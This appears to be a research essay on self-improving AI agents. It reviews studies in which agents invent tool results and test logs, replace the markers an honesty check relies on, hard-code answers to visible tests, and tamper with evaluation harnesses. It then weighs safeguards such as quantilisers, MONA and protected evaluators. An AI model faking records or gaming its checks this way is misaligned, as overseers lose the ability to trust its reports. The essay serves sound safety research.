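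HyperAgents also improved on tasks it had not seen. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 71%, although part of this gain came from learning to answer in the required format. The agents also began keeping notes on their own performance. In one note, an agent recorded that accuracy had fallen from 61% in version 64 to 52% in version 66, because version 66 accepted 94% of papers. The agent then rewrote its instructions to correct this, which is a simple form of what Demski calls calibration.

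### An agent that defeated a check on its honesty

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log, it invented a run of six passing tests. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later read a log it had faked and wrongly concluded that its code had passed. The benchmark runs its own tests, so a fake log could mislead the agent without raising its benchmark score.

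Zhang, Hu and colleagues then asked the system to reduce these false claims. The harness put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn two points on each of three SWE-bench tasks, one for avoiding imitation and one for using tools in every call to the model. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

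In a run of 150 rounds, one agent averaged 1.67 points without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the check relied on with records in a different format, so the check could no longer detect false claims, though the model could still make them. The two agents' scores differed by a total of one point across the three tasks, which ranked the worse solution first.

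The change may not have been deliberate cheating. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, and the agent couldn't see the check's code. The agent might have been tidying its own code, against its instructions, and got a high score by luck. But the researchers found that agents defeated the check more often when they could see its code, which suggests that some of them used what they knew about it.

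The agent changed the logging code, which it could edit and which the evaluator relied on, but not the evaluator itself. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this kind of input tampering from tampering with the reward function, and keeping the evaluator unchanged doesn't prevent it. The researchers caught it because the system keeps a history of every change.

### An audit of five systems

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined published records from five systems to find out how common such edits are. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also studies risks that emerge as language-model agents change themselves. Later versions inherit the edits that a system keeps, so breaches can accumulate.

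The audit counts an edit as harness tampering if it breaks an obligation that the harness should meet. In one example, a two-line edit replaces an agent's measured accuracy with 1.0 just before saving it. The audit classifies each edit by the operation it affects:

- Execution loads and runs a version of the agent.
- Evaluation turns the agent's output into scores or judgements.
- Selection decides which versions to keep.
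- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation passes code, memory or context to later rounds.

It also records which of seven obligations the edit breaks. Scores should measure what they are meant to measure, records should match what happened, and calculations should follow the agreed procedure. The agent should stay within its permissions and leave protected files intact. Results should be attributed to the right source, and nothing required should be missing. The edit that saves a false accuracy figure affects recording and breaks the obligation that records match what happened.

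Real changes aren't reliably labelled as tampering or innocent, so Wang, Zhang and Shao first tested possible auditors on planted edits. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows. In each pair, one edit was tampering and the other was innocent, but both were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose. When models had to find the tampering themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, finding 86.7% of it and wrongly flagging 9.3% of the innocent edits. For the audit, the researchers chose the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, at about 3% of the cost.

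| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final agent | Operation most notably affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown | Execution (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | Evaluation (38%) |

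ADAS designs new agents by writing their code, and its records don't show which version descended from which. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness.

### How far to trust the audit

The flagged percentages count whole iterations, while Luna's error rates apply to single edits, so Luna has more chances to be wrong in an iteration with many edits. If it independently flags each innocent edit 6.3% of the time, a change with 10 innocent edits has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, and a change with 20 has a 73% chance. At 20 edits, false alarms alone would match the rate for HyperAgents. They probably aren't the whole explanation, because 20 such edits would also produce about 1.3 false findings per iteration, more than the 0.94 in the audit. The planted innocent edits were also unusually hard to clear, since each one closely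 resembled tampering. But a system that makes larger changes will tend to have more of its iterations flagged, even if its edits are no worse.

The usual correction for an imperfect test also breaks down. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share and divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. For ADAS, this gives

(84.6 − 6.3) / (74.9 − 6.3) = 1.14,

which would mean that 114% of its iterations contained tampering. The error rates measured on planted edits therefore can't apply directly to whole iterations of ADAS, which was not one of the systems used in that test. Wang, Zhang and Shao also inspected a sample of Luna's real predictions by hand, but the main text of their paper doesn't report how many were right.

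The definition also creates a problem for anyone looking for self-deception because, by design, the labels don't depend on what the model intended or whether the edit benefited the agent. An edit that accidentally drops half of a log counts as much as one that fakes a perfect score. This helps explain why Zhang, Hu and colleagues could review the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes and find nothing malicious, while the audit flagged 63.1% of its iterations. It also explains how a system with so many findings could make large gains on tests and models that were not used in its selection.

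The audit classified 59% of its HyperAgents findings as evaluation, although the system's evaluator was fixed. This is possible because the audit classifies an edit by what the code does, regardless of which component contains it. HyperAgents wrote its own code for tracking performance, and one of its tasks was to judge papers, so some edits could count as evaluation without affecting the official scores. The 59% is also a rough guide at best, because Luna's classifications are unreliable. It both detected the tampering and named the right operation for only 40.2% of planted edits, or a little over half of those it detected.

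The findings in the final agents don't show that selection favours tampering either, because they could have accumulated through inheritance alone. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's average of 1.18 findings per iteration, three successive changes would leave about 3.5 findings if none were removed. For HyperAgents, five or six changes would be enough to produce 5.2. Showing that tampering helped agents win would require finding it more often among the winners' ancestors than among comparable agents that left no successful descendants.

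Some of these flawed edits entered in the first ten rounds and were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds, which is worrying. Tětek and colleagues proved that small errors can grow under repeated self-modification, but the audit didn't measure whether the edits that lasted made later decisions worse.

### Selecting agents by a hidden grade

In one system, a form of cheating became less common as the agent rewrote itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which improves an agent that does machine-learning research. The researchers work at Weco AI, which also developed the human-designed agent used for comparison.

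AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task, such as training a model, and tries to raise a visible score. When its fixed budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. The rewrite replaces that version only if it earns a higher grade.

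An inner agent that exploits the visible score gains nothing unless its solution also does well on the private data. This seems to have mattered, because across three runs about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current version on the visible score. A loop that selected by that score would have favoured them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, agents plan their next change by studying logs from the benchmark that determines their score.

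The private grade isn't hidden from the outer agent, though, which reads it after every attempt. The main run tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven, so the optimiser's curse could have inflated the winner's grade. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested several versions on other benchmarks:

| Agent | Reward hacking | Programming contests (score) | Machine-learning competitions (percentile) | Weather forecasting (gain in skill) |
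|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 1,536 | 67.8 | 0.26 |
| Version 47 | 39% | 1,713 | 73.0 | 0.80 |
| Version 85 | 32% | 1,790 | 72.2 | 0.79 |
| Human-designed | 39% | 1,511 | 70.8 | 0.40 |

To measure reward hacking, the researchers had each agent speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agent saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation. They then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half that speedup during training.

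The percentages are based on only 38 cases, each pairing a kernel with a training program. They correspond to 21 cases for the original agent, 15 for version 47, 12 for version 85 and 15 for the human-designed agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, but they may not be, because the same kernel can be used in several programs. Version 85 had only three fewer cases than the human-designed agent. An agent could also lower its rate by failing to speed up any kernels, although version 85's good results elsewhere make that unlikely. The decline is encouraging, but it needs to be replicated in other runs.

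Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused it. The most likely cause is a sentence that version 85 adds to every request for code, reminding the model that a private test will score its solution and that it should prefer robust approaches. Researchers could check this by adding the same sentence to the original agent's requests. Version 85 also divides its effort among several strategies instead of always building on the highest-scoring solution, which may make it less likely to keep refining an exploit.

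Version 85 also introduced a penalty for unusually high scores, in case they are lucky, but this can't be responsible because it preserves the ranking of the solutions. When the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. Halving every rating in the earlier model of patches has the same limitation. AIDE² also tried at least five rules that could override a narrow winner, a more direct response to the optimiser's curse, but none improved its grade.

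Version 85 repaired part of its own evaluation. For one task, the held-out scoring script failed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent could have exploited the broken evaluation but fixed it instead. The patch still changed how the agent's own work was scored, and an auditor that ignored intent and benefit might well flag it.

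The falling rate and the audit's high rates are compatible because the audit counts suspect edits to a harness, while the kernel test measures whether an agent's solutions work in realistic use. Neither study applied its test to the other's systems. Hidden grading might explain why AIDE² did better, but so might its single added sentence or its newer models. A fair comparison would run the same system twice, selecting once by the visible score and once by the private grade.

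### What visible tests miss

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), also from Weco AI, shows more directly how selection by a visible score goes wrong in ordinary programming tasks. It gave coding agents 30 tasks that ranged from a simple file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. Held-out tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. The benchmark reports the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

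In one run, the agent had to write a compiler for the programming language C. Instead, it used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier, the agent had written an actual compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search compared only scores on the visible tests, so it discarded this compiler in favour of the lookup table.

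Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping data couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had produced. Larger tasks created more opportunities for such failures. At the 90th percentile, the gap between visible and held-out pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

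Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which is too broad. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they were worse at combining features. An incomplete test suite can also produce a gap without any cheating. The researchers tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision without seeing any of the benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the others. The gap arose mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which the test suite used in its development had never checked for.

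Adding harder visible tests had mixed effects. Tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but broader tests widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. This complicates Shah's case for stronger evaluators, since a better test helps only if the agent can meet its requirements.

An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, looked at longer searches. On kernel tasks, the share of runs that improved the visible score exceeded the share that improved real performance by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. The researchers also had the agent review its own search for signs that it was exploiting the test. This is relevant to Turner's proposal, which relies on agents recognising when they are about to mislead themselves.

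| When the agent reviewed its search | Reward hacking on kernels | Reward hacking on algorithm design |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After an improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews after 15% of steps seemed to help while reviews after 10% or 20% didn't, and there is no obvious reason for the difference, so some of the apparent benefit is probably chance. The three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing their own exploits. The models were also still optimising for the visible score, whereas Turner's agent would aim for the real result. But the experiment gives no reason to assume that asking an agent to look for its own exploits will make it notice them.

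### Which cases are self-deception

To tell whether a case is self-deception, it helps to check whether the search would have made the same choice with a correct rating, because a wrong rating alone isn't enough.

| Case | Changed the agent itself? | Would a correct rating have changed the choice? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that removed the tool-use markers | Yes | Yes | Self-deception |
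| Invented test log | No | Unknown | False record that misled its author |
| Polyglot gain that shrank on the full benchmark | Yes | Probably not | Optimiser's curse |
| Lookup-table compiler | No | Yes | Exploitation of a test |
| Database with features that didn't combine | No | Unknown | Overfitting to an incomplete test |
| Edits flagged by the audit | Mostly | Unknown | Probably a mixture |

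The removed markers are the clearest case, but only if "the agent" means the whole self-modifying system, including its archive and scoring. The model that wrote the edit couldn't see the check and may not have been trying to defeat it. The system still gave the edit a perfect score, which made the resulting version a favoured parent for later ones. People outside the system had to discover the mistake.

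The invented log is closer to self-deception in the everyday sense, because the agent came to believe its own false report, but nothing suggests that it had searched for a report that would get its code accepted. The lookup table did come from that kind of search, and a correct score would have favoured the genuine compiler. However, the agent produced the program, which was not part of the agent itself. A self-modifying agent that selected its own planner in the same way could replace a mediocre planner with a useless one.

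For most of the audit's findings, nobody has tested whether the flagged edit exploited the evaluator or was just careless. Researchers could remove each flagged edit from a final agent and run the agent again on the visible tests and held-out ones. If only the visible score fell, the edit had been exploiting the evaluator. If neither score changed, it was probably a careless edit that the agent had inherited along with something useful.

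## Should an agent search less widely while changing itself?

When an agent makes a bad edit to one of its tools, it can undo the edit once it notices the damage. A bad edit to its evaluator may stop it from noticing the damage, and later versions will inherit the edit. An agent therefore has a reason to search less widely among changes to itself than among other plans. But a narrow search also finds fewer real improvements, and it offers little protection if the agent already tends to think up flawed options.

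### The case for special caution

In the earlier model of patches, the evaluator overrates one patch in a million by 100 points. Installing a flawed patch only wastes a change, and the agent does best by examining about 50,000 patches. If a flawed patch instead reduces the agent's score by 1,000 points, because it breaks the evaluator and makes all later choices worse, the best number to examine falls to a little over 200. The agent then gains about 1.7 points per change after allowing for the risk. If it examined 50,000, it would lose about 46 points per change on average.

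How widely an agent should search therefore depends on how much harm its worst mistake would do. For most plans, the harm is limited because the agent can choose better next time. Tětek and colleagues showed why this may not hold for self-modification, which can remove the procedure the agent would need to choose well next time.

The argument applies less to changes that somebody can reverse. If an outside test would catch the damage and trigger a return to the old version, with a loss of 10 points, the best number of patches to examine goes back up to about 13,000. An agent could also vary its caution with the type of patch, searching widely for a faster file parser and narrowly for a new evaluator.

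### What a narrow search gives up

If the evaluator has no such flaw, an agent that stops at 200 patches gains 1.9 points per change instead of 3.0, losing more than a third of each improvement for no benefit. The loss may also build up, because an agent that has improved less is worse at finding its next improvement.

Some evidence suggests that searching more widely helps real agents. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, varied how many versions of itself a coding agent built in each round. Its average score on three benchmarks rose from 70.5% with three versions to 76.1% with seven, then levelled off at 75.6% with nine. These searches are tiny compared with the thousands of patches in the model, so they don't show at what point searching more widely would become dangerous.

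A more serious objection is that counting the options in the final choice can miss most of the search. Suppose an agent compares only ten patches, but each is the best of 1,000 drafts according to the same evaluator. The agent has searched 10,000 drafts, and the share of flawed patches among its ten options has risen from one in a million to about one in 1,000. A model that learns from past acceptances can also raise this share without discarding any drafts, because training has already moved it towards whatever the evaluator overrates. If it can read the evaluator's code, it might write a flawed patch at the first attempt. A limit on search therefore has to cover how the agent generates its options as well as how it chooses among them.

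### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, from a 2016 workshop paper, is a limit of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarised the paper in *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws an action at random from that fraction.

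The guarantee follows from the way the probabilities change. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so the probability Q(a) that it chooses action a is at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

If c is 1 for harmful actions and 0 for all others, the two sums are the probabilities of harm. An action from the quantiliser is therefore at most 1/q times as likely to be harmful as one drawn from the trusted distribution.

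With q = 1% and one harmful patch in a million, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per change. Over 1,000 changes, the risk of accepting at least one harmful patch could reach about 10%. The designers don't need to know which patches are harmful or why the evaluator overrates them. But a patch that alters the trusted distribution or the random draw voids the guarantee for later changes.

In the patch model, the flawed patches always rank at the top, so the actual risk equals the limit:

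| Fraction q | Chance of a flawed patch | Average true gain | Average result if a flawed patch costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.38 | 1.38 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 2.77 | −7.2 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 | 2.86 | −97 |

A quantiliser also avoids the weakness that Kwa and colleagues found in penalties for average divergence. In the earlier example of an enormous error, a quantiliser with q = 1% could raise the chance from 10⁻¹⁸ to at most 10⁻¹⁶, rather than 10⁻⁵, because its limit applies to each action separately.

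Another of Taylor's theorems applies when the designers know only that the trusted policy keeps the hidden cost low on average. In that case, no other method gets more utility than quantilization for the same worst-case expected cost. A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction for general readers, calls this theorem the important part of the work. Carey (2019) gives the intuition in *When to use quantilization*. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than the trusted distribution does, the hidden cost might all lie in that action.

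Carey also shows that the result depends on what the ratings leave out. If the hidden effects can only be harmful but have no limit, quantilising is best. If the hidden losses are small and limited, the agent may do better to take the top-rated action. If the hidden effects could be enormously good or bad, only copying the trusted distribution gives any guarantee, because the distribution's value may come from rare benefits that a quantiliser discards. Carey thinks this last case is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task. It seems to fit a change to an agent's own planner too, since such a change affects everything the agent does afterwards.

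### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Turner objects that somebody has to choose a quantiliser's base distribution and threshold. He asks whether any threshold would select mostly plans that produce real diamonds, especially if all plans are equally likely under the base distribution. For patches, a uniform distribution would be useless, because nearly every random string of characters fails to run.

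The usual reply is to replace the uniform distribution with one based on what people do. Carey argues that people writing a reward function may forget to penalise some failures, but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. A self-patching agent could draw from patches like those experienced programmers write. This answers the objection to the uniform distribution, but the agent still needs a model that accurately reproduces the programmers' habits, including how rarely they do something disastrous. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

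The introduction to quantilisers describes them as choosing from "lots of mild actions and very few extreme actions". This is true only if the generator produces them in those proportions. If one in 100 of its patches were harmful, the limit on the risk from a quantiliser with q = 1% would be 100%, which guarantees nothing. The audit of self-improving agents gives little reason to assume that only one in a million patches by language models is harmful, even if many of the edits it flagged were harmless.

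*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes setting the threshold from an estimate of how reliably the agent represents its goal, so that an agent with a poor measure of its goal would optimise less. The threshold would then no longer be arbitrary, but an agent that overestimates this reliability would search too widely.

Ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI notes, and a series of self-modifications has the same structure. For example, three patches might be harmless separately but together disable the agent's tests. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn from the trusted distribution at its turn, all three will be drawn once in a billion series. A quantiliser with q = 1% may choose each with a probability of 1 in 10, and therefore all three once in 1,000 series. If it instead drew the whole series of three at once, the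 risk would be at most one in ten million, but the agent would have to plan all its changes in advance.

### Thresholds, pessimism and several evaluators

Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough. If an agent draws patches at random from a trusted distribution and takes the first one rated above 4, it behaves exactly like a quantiliser with q = 0.23%. Its chance of installing a flawed patch is about 1 in 2,300, and its average gain is 2.2. A threshold is safe only if ordinary good patches can reach it. If the agent requires a rating of 10, almost nothing except a flawed patch will pass.

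The agent also has to keep satisficing. MIRI describes an old objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would easily meet the threshold. A self-modifying agent could do this simply by patching itself to search more widely. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will avoid such a step if it is bizarre under the trusted distribution. But programmers often improve search routines, so a patch that widens the search might look ordinary.

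Pessimistic ratings mark down options that have little evidence behind them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for their success rate. An agent that has passed five tests out of five scores 0.61, while one that has passed 80 out of 100 scores 0.73. The rule corrects for lucky results on small samples, but not for a test that measures the wrong thing. An agent that exploits such a test 100 times out of 100 scores 0.97.

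An ensemble of evaluators can catch some of these errors. If two evaluators each independently overrate one patch in a million, both will overrate the same patch only once in a trillion. Even without rare flaws, averaging the scores of two independent evaluators raises the gain from a search of 1,000 patches from 2.29 to 2.65. But if both have the same blind spot, the second adds no protection against it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made similar errors.

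### Shorter horizons and protected evaluators

Designers can also limit how far ahead an agent optimises. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed doing this through myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer judges it will be later. Rewards from later steps do not count towards earlier ones.

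In one experiment with MONA, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests because they made its code more likely to pass. With MONA it didn't learn this, because easy tests earned no reward in the first step unless the overseer approved of them. Similarly, under MONA, an agent that weakened its own evaluator would get no credit for the high ratings that followed. However, the method depends on the overseer's foresight and doesn't prevent an exploit that earns reward within a single step. It also misses improvements whose value the overseer can't recognise in advance.

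Keeping the evaluator where the agent can't edit it is simpler, and most of the systems in the previous section do this to some extent. The altered logs in the Darwin Gödel Machine showed that the evaluator's inputs, its records and the program that acts on its verdicts need protection too.

| Safeguard | Mechanism | Guarantee | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | Random draw from the top of a trusted distribution | Risk at most 1/q times the base rate | Smaller gains | Harmful patches are common in the distribution |
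| Satisficing | Stops at an acceptable rating | Same as a quantiliser if it draws at random | Misses better patches | The threshold is too high |
| Pessimistic ratings | Mark down uncertain options | Limits luck, if the uncertainty is right | Slow to accept new ideas | Confident errors |
| Ensemble | Combines several evaluators | Strong if errors are independent | More computing | Shared errors |
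| MONA | No credit for later rewards | Removes the reward for multi-step exploits | Depends on the overseer's foresight | Exploits within one step |
| Protected evaluator | Blocks edits to the scoring | Rules out direct edits, if the barrier holds | The evaluator can't improve | Editable inputs, or mistakes already present |

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A fixed evaluator may become useless as the agent improves. Iacob and colleagues let an agent repeatedly rewrite the code and prompts it used to write scientific papers, without training new model weights. When the reviewer stayed the same, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer be used to tell a better writer from a worse one.

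Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets evaluators evolve as well. Each version in its archive contains agents that do tasks, agents that judge the work, and an agent that edits all of them. Only the program that runs the search and records scores is fixed. The search works as follows:

1. For a set period, one frozen evaluator judges all the work that needs a learned judge.
2. Meanwhile, the system tests rival evaluators on examples with known answers, such as human decisions about papers or patches that passed or failed real tests.
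3. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it has a higher pessimistic score on those examples. The current evaluator wins ties.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and starts the next period.

Scoring evaluators on examples with known answers prevents an evaluator from choosing its own successor. If the system's estimates of two evaluators' scores are each within 0.02 of the truth, the true score of the one it selects can be at most 0.04 below the other's. This bound covers only performance on those examples, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that weak or biased examples would let the evaluators drift.

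In the main coding experiment, which ran only one search for each method, the resulting agent passed 23 of only 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. On Polyglot, the scores were 119 and 116 of 166 tasks (71.7% and 69.9%).

The coding result is also weak evidence about the effect of better evaluation. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it produced the winning agent. The reviewers it used until then accepted at least 93% of patches that failed the real tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The gain may have come from edits that improved code the programmer and reviewer share, or from chance. The final reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of passing ones.

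Paper reviewing provides clearer evidence that evaluators can correct a known bias. A reviewer that evolved in the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind. Its accuracy on human decisions was 80%, compared with 88% for the biased reviewer.

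The writers also improved, according to a panel of four automated reviewers whose average acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. But the reviewers disagreed widely, accepting between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers, and no human experts judged the papers. It is therefore unclear whether the writers became better at science or at pleasing this kind of reviewer.

### Improving without benchmark scores

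Ren and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed task scores from the loop. Their system, ELITE, has a coding agent read its own code and propose seven improvements. The agent builds each one separately from the same starting version, and automatic checks discard versions that don't compile, load or meet other basic requirements. The agent then compares the surviving versions, picks out features that would work well together, and writes them into a new version. If this passes a stricter set of checks, it becomes the starting point for the next round.

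The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the related Huxley–Gödel Machine, which judges a version partly by how well its descendants perform. Both of those systems used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot played no part in any system's search:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
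| Original | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, but keeping the top-scoring version | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

These figures are averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, except for the variant that kept the top-scoring version, which was run once. The two score-guided systems gained over 26 points on the tasks they had optimised for and almost nothing elsewhere. ELITE gained nearly as much on those tasks without using them, and it also improved on the other two benchmarks. It led on both in every run, although each had only 50 tasks.

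The variant that kept the top-scoring version is the most useful comparison, because it had the same generator and the same seven options as ELITE. It did better on the tasks used for selection and worse on the others, as one would expect if some of its gains were specific to those tasks. But it also chose one whole version instead of combining several, so selecting by score may not explain the whole difference. When a model chose one version by comparing them in pairs, without any task scores, it did even worse on Polyglot, at 46%.

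ELITE still has an evaluator. It instructs the agent to shortlist the versions with the "strongest" mechanisms, so selection depends partly on the agent's opinion of the code, where other methods would use test scores. The agent could overrate a feature that looks impressive, and two of the five accepted updates in one run lowered its performance on SWE-bench Pro. The original agent also had obvious problems, such as failing to report command errors. Reading the code may become less effective once the agent has fixed such problems.

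Without the automatic checks, the agent became worse than the original on all three benchmarks (last row of the table). The checks can't detect improvements, but they block changes that would damage the agent's basic ability to work, including its ability to make the next change.

### Which safeguard addresses which failure

None of these designs protects against all four ways in which a bad patch can win.

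| Failure | Most direct safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator makes a mistake | Comparison with ground truth, or a held-out test | Mistakes that the ground truth or test shares |
| The agent tampers with the evaluator | An evaluator, inputs and records that the agent can't edit | Flaws in the barrier |
| A patch replaces the agent's goal | Judging the patch by the present goal, with outside approval | Changes whose effects nobody foresees |
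| The evidence is misleading | Evaluators that use independent sources of evidence | Deception that affects all the sources |

Quantilisers can reduce the risk of all four, but only if the patches that cause them are rare in the trusted distribution. Pessimistic ratings and larger test budgets mainly address ordinary noise. Proof-based gates can rule out a mistaken evaluation if their axioms are true. ELITE's approach removes the pressure to exploit a benchmark, but its checks would not detect a patch that quietly changed the agent's goal.

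The safeguards can also conflict. If an evaluator is completely protected, the search can't improve it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine compromises by making its evaluators editable but keeping its examples and scoring program fixed. An agent could combine these fixed parts with a quantiliser for choosing among proposed changes to the evaluator, though nobody has tested that combination.

### Testing narrower search at equal capability

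A fair test of whether narrow search is safer compares agents that have reached the same real ability. If researchers instead compare agents after the same number of changes, the one that searches narrowly will almost always look safer because it will have improved less. It needs more changes to reach the same ability, and each change is another chance for something to go wrong.

In the patch model, whether narrow or wide search is safer depends on the risk of installing a change. To gain a total of 100 points, an agent that picks the best of ten patches needs about 92 changes, and its chance of ever installing a flawed patch is about 0.09%. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 needs only 44 changes, but its chance is 4.3%, so narrow search is much safer. But if every change, however carefully chosen, also has a 1% chance of breaking something during installation, the narrow searcher has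 a 60% chance of at least one failure of either kind, compared with 39% for the wide searcher.

To find out which case is closer to reality, researchers could plant several flaws in the evaluator of a self-modifying coding agent. Some should be rare and others common, and some should let a patch damage the evaluator itself. Groups of agents would start with the same model, patch generator and evaluator, and differ only in how many patches they compare before each change. One group could use a quantiliser, and another could choose its own search width, to test Turner's prediction.

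The researchers would measure ability with held-out tasks that never influence the search, and stop each agent when it reaches a fixed score. They would then count the harmful changes each agent had accepted and test its final evaluator on a new set of good and bad patches. The results would favour narrower search if the agents that used it had accepted fewer harmful changes and kept better evaluators at the same score. The generator should stay frozen in the main comparison so that it can't learn to favour flawed patches. Repeating the experiment with a generator that learns from accepted patches would show how much of the benefit remains.
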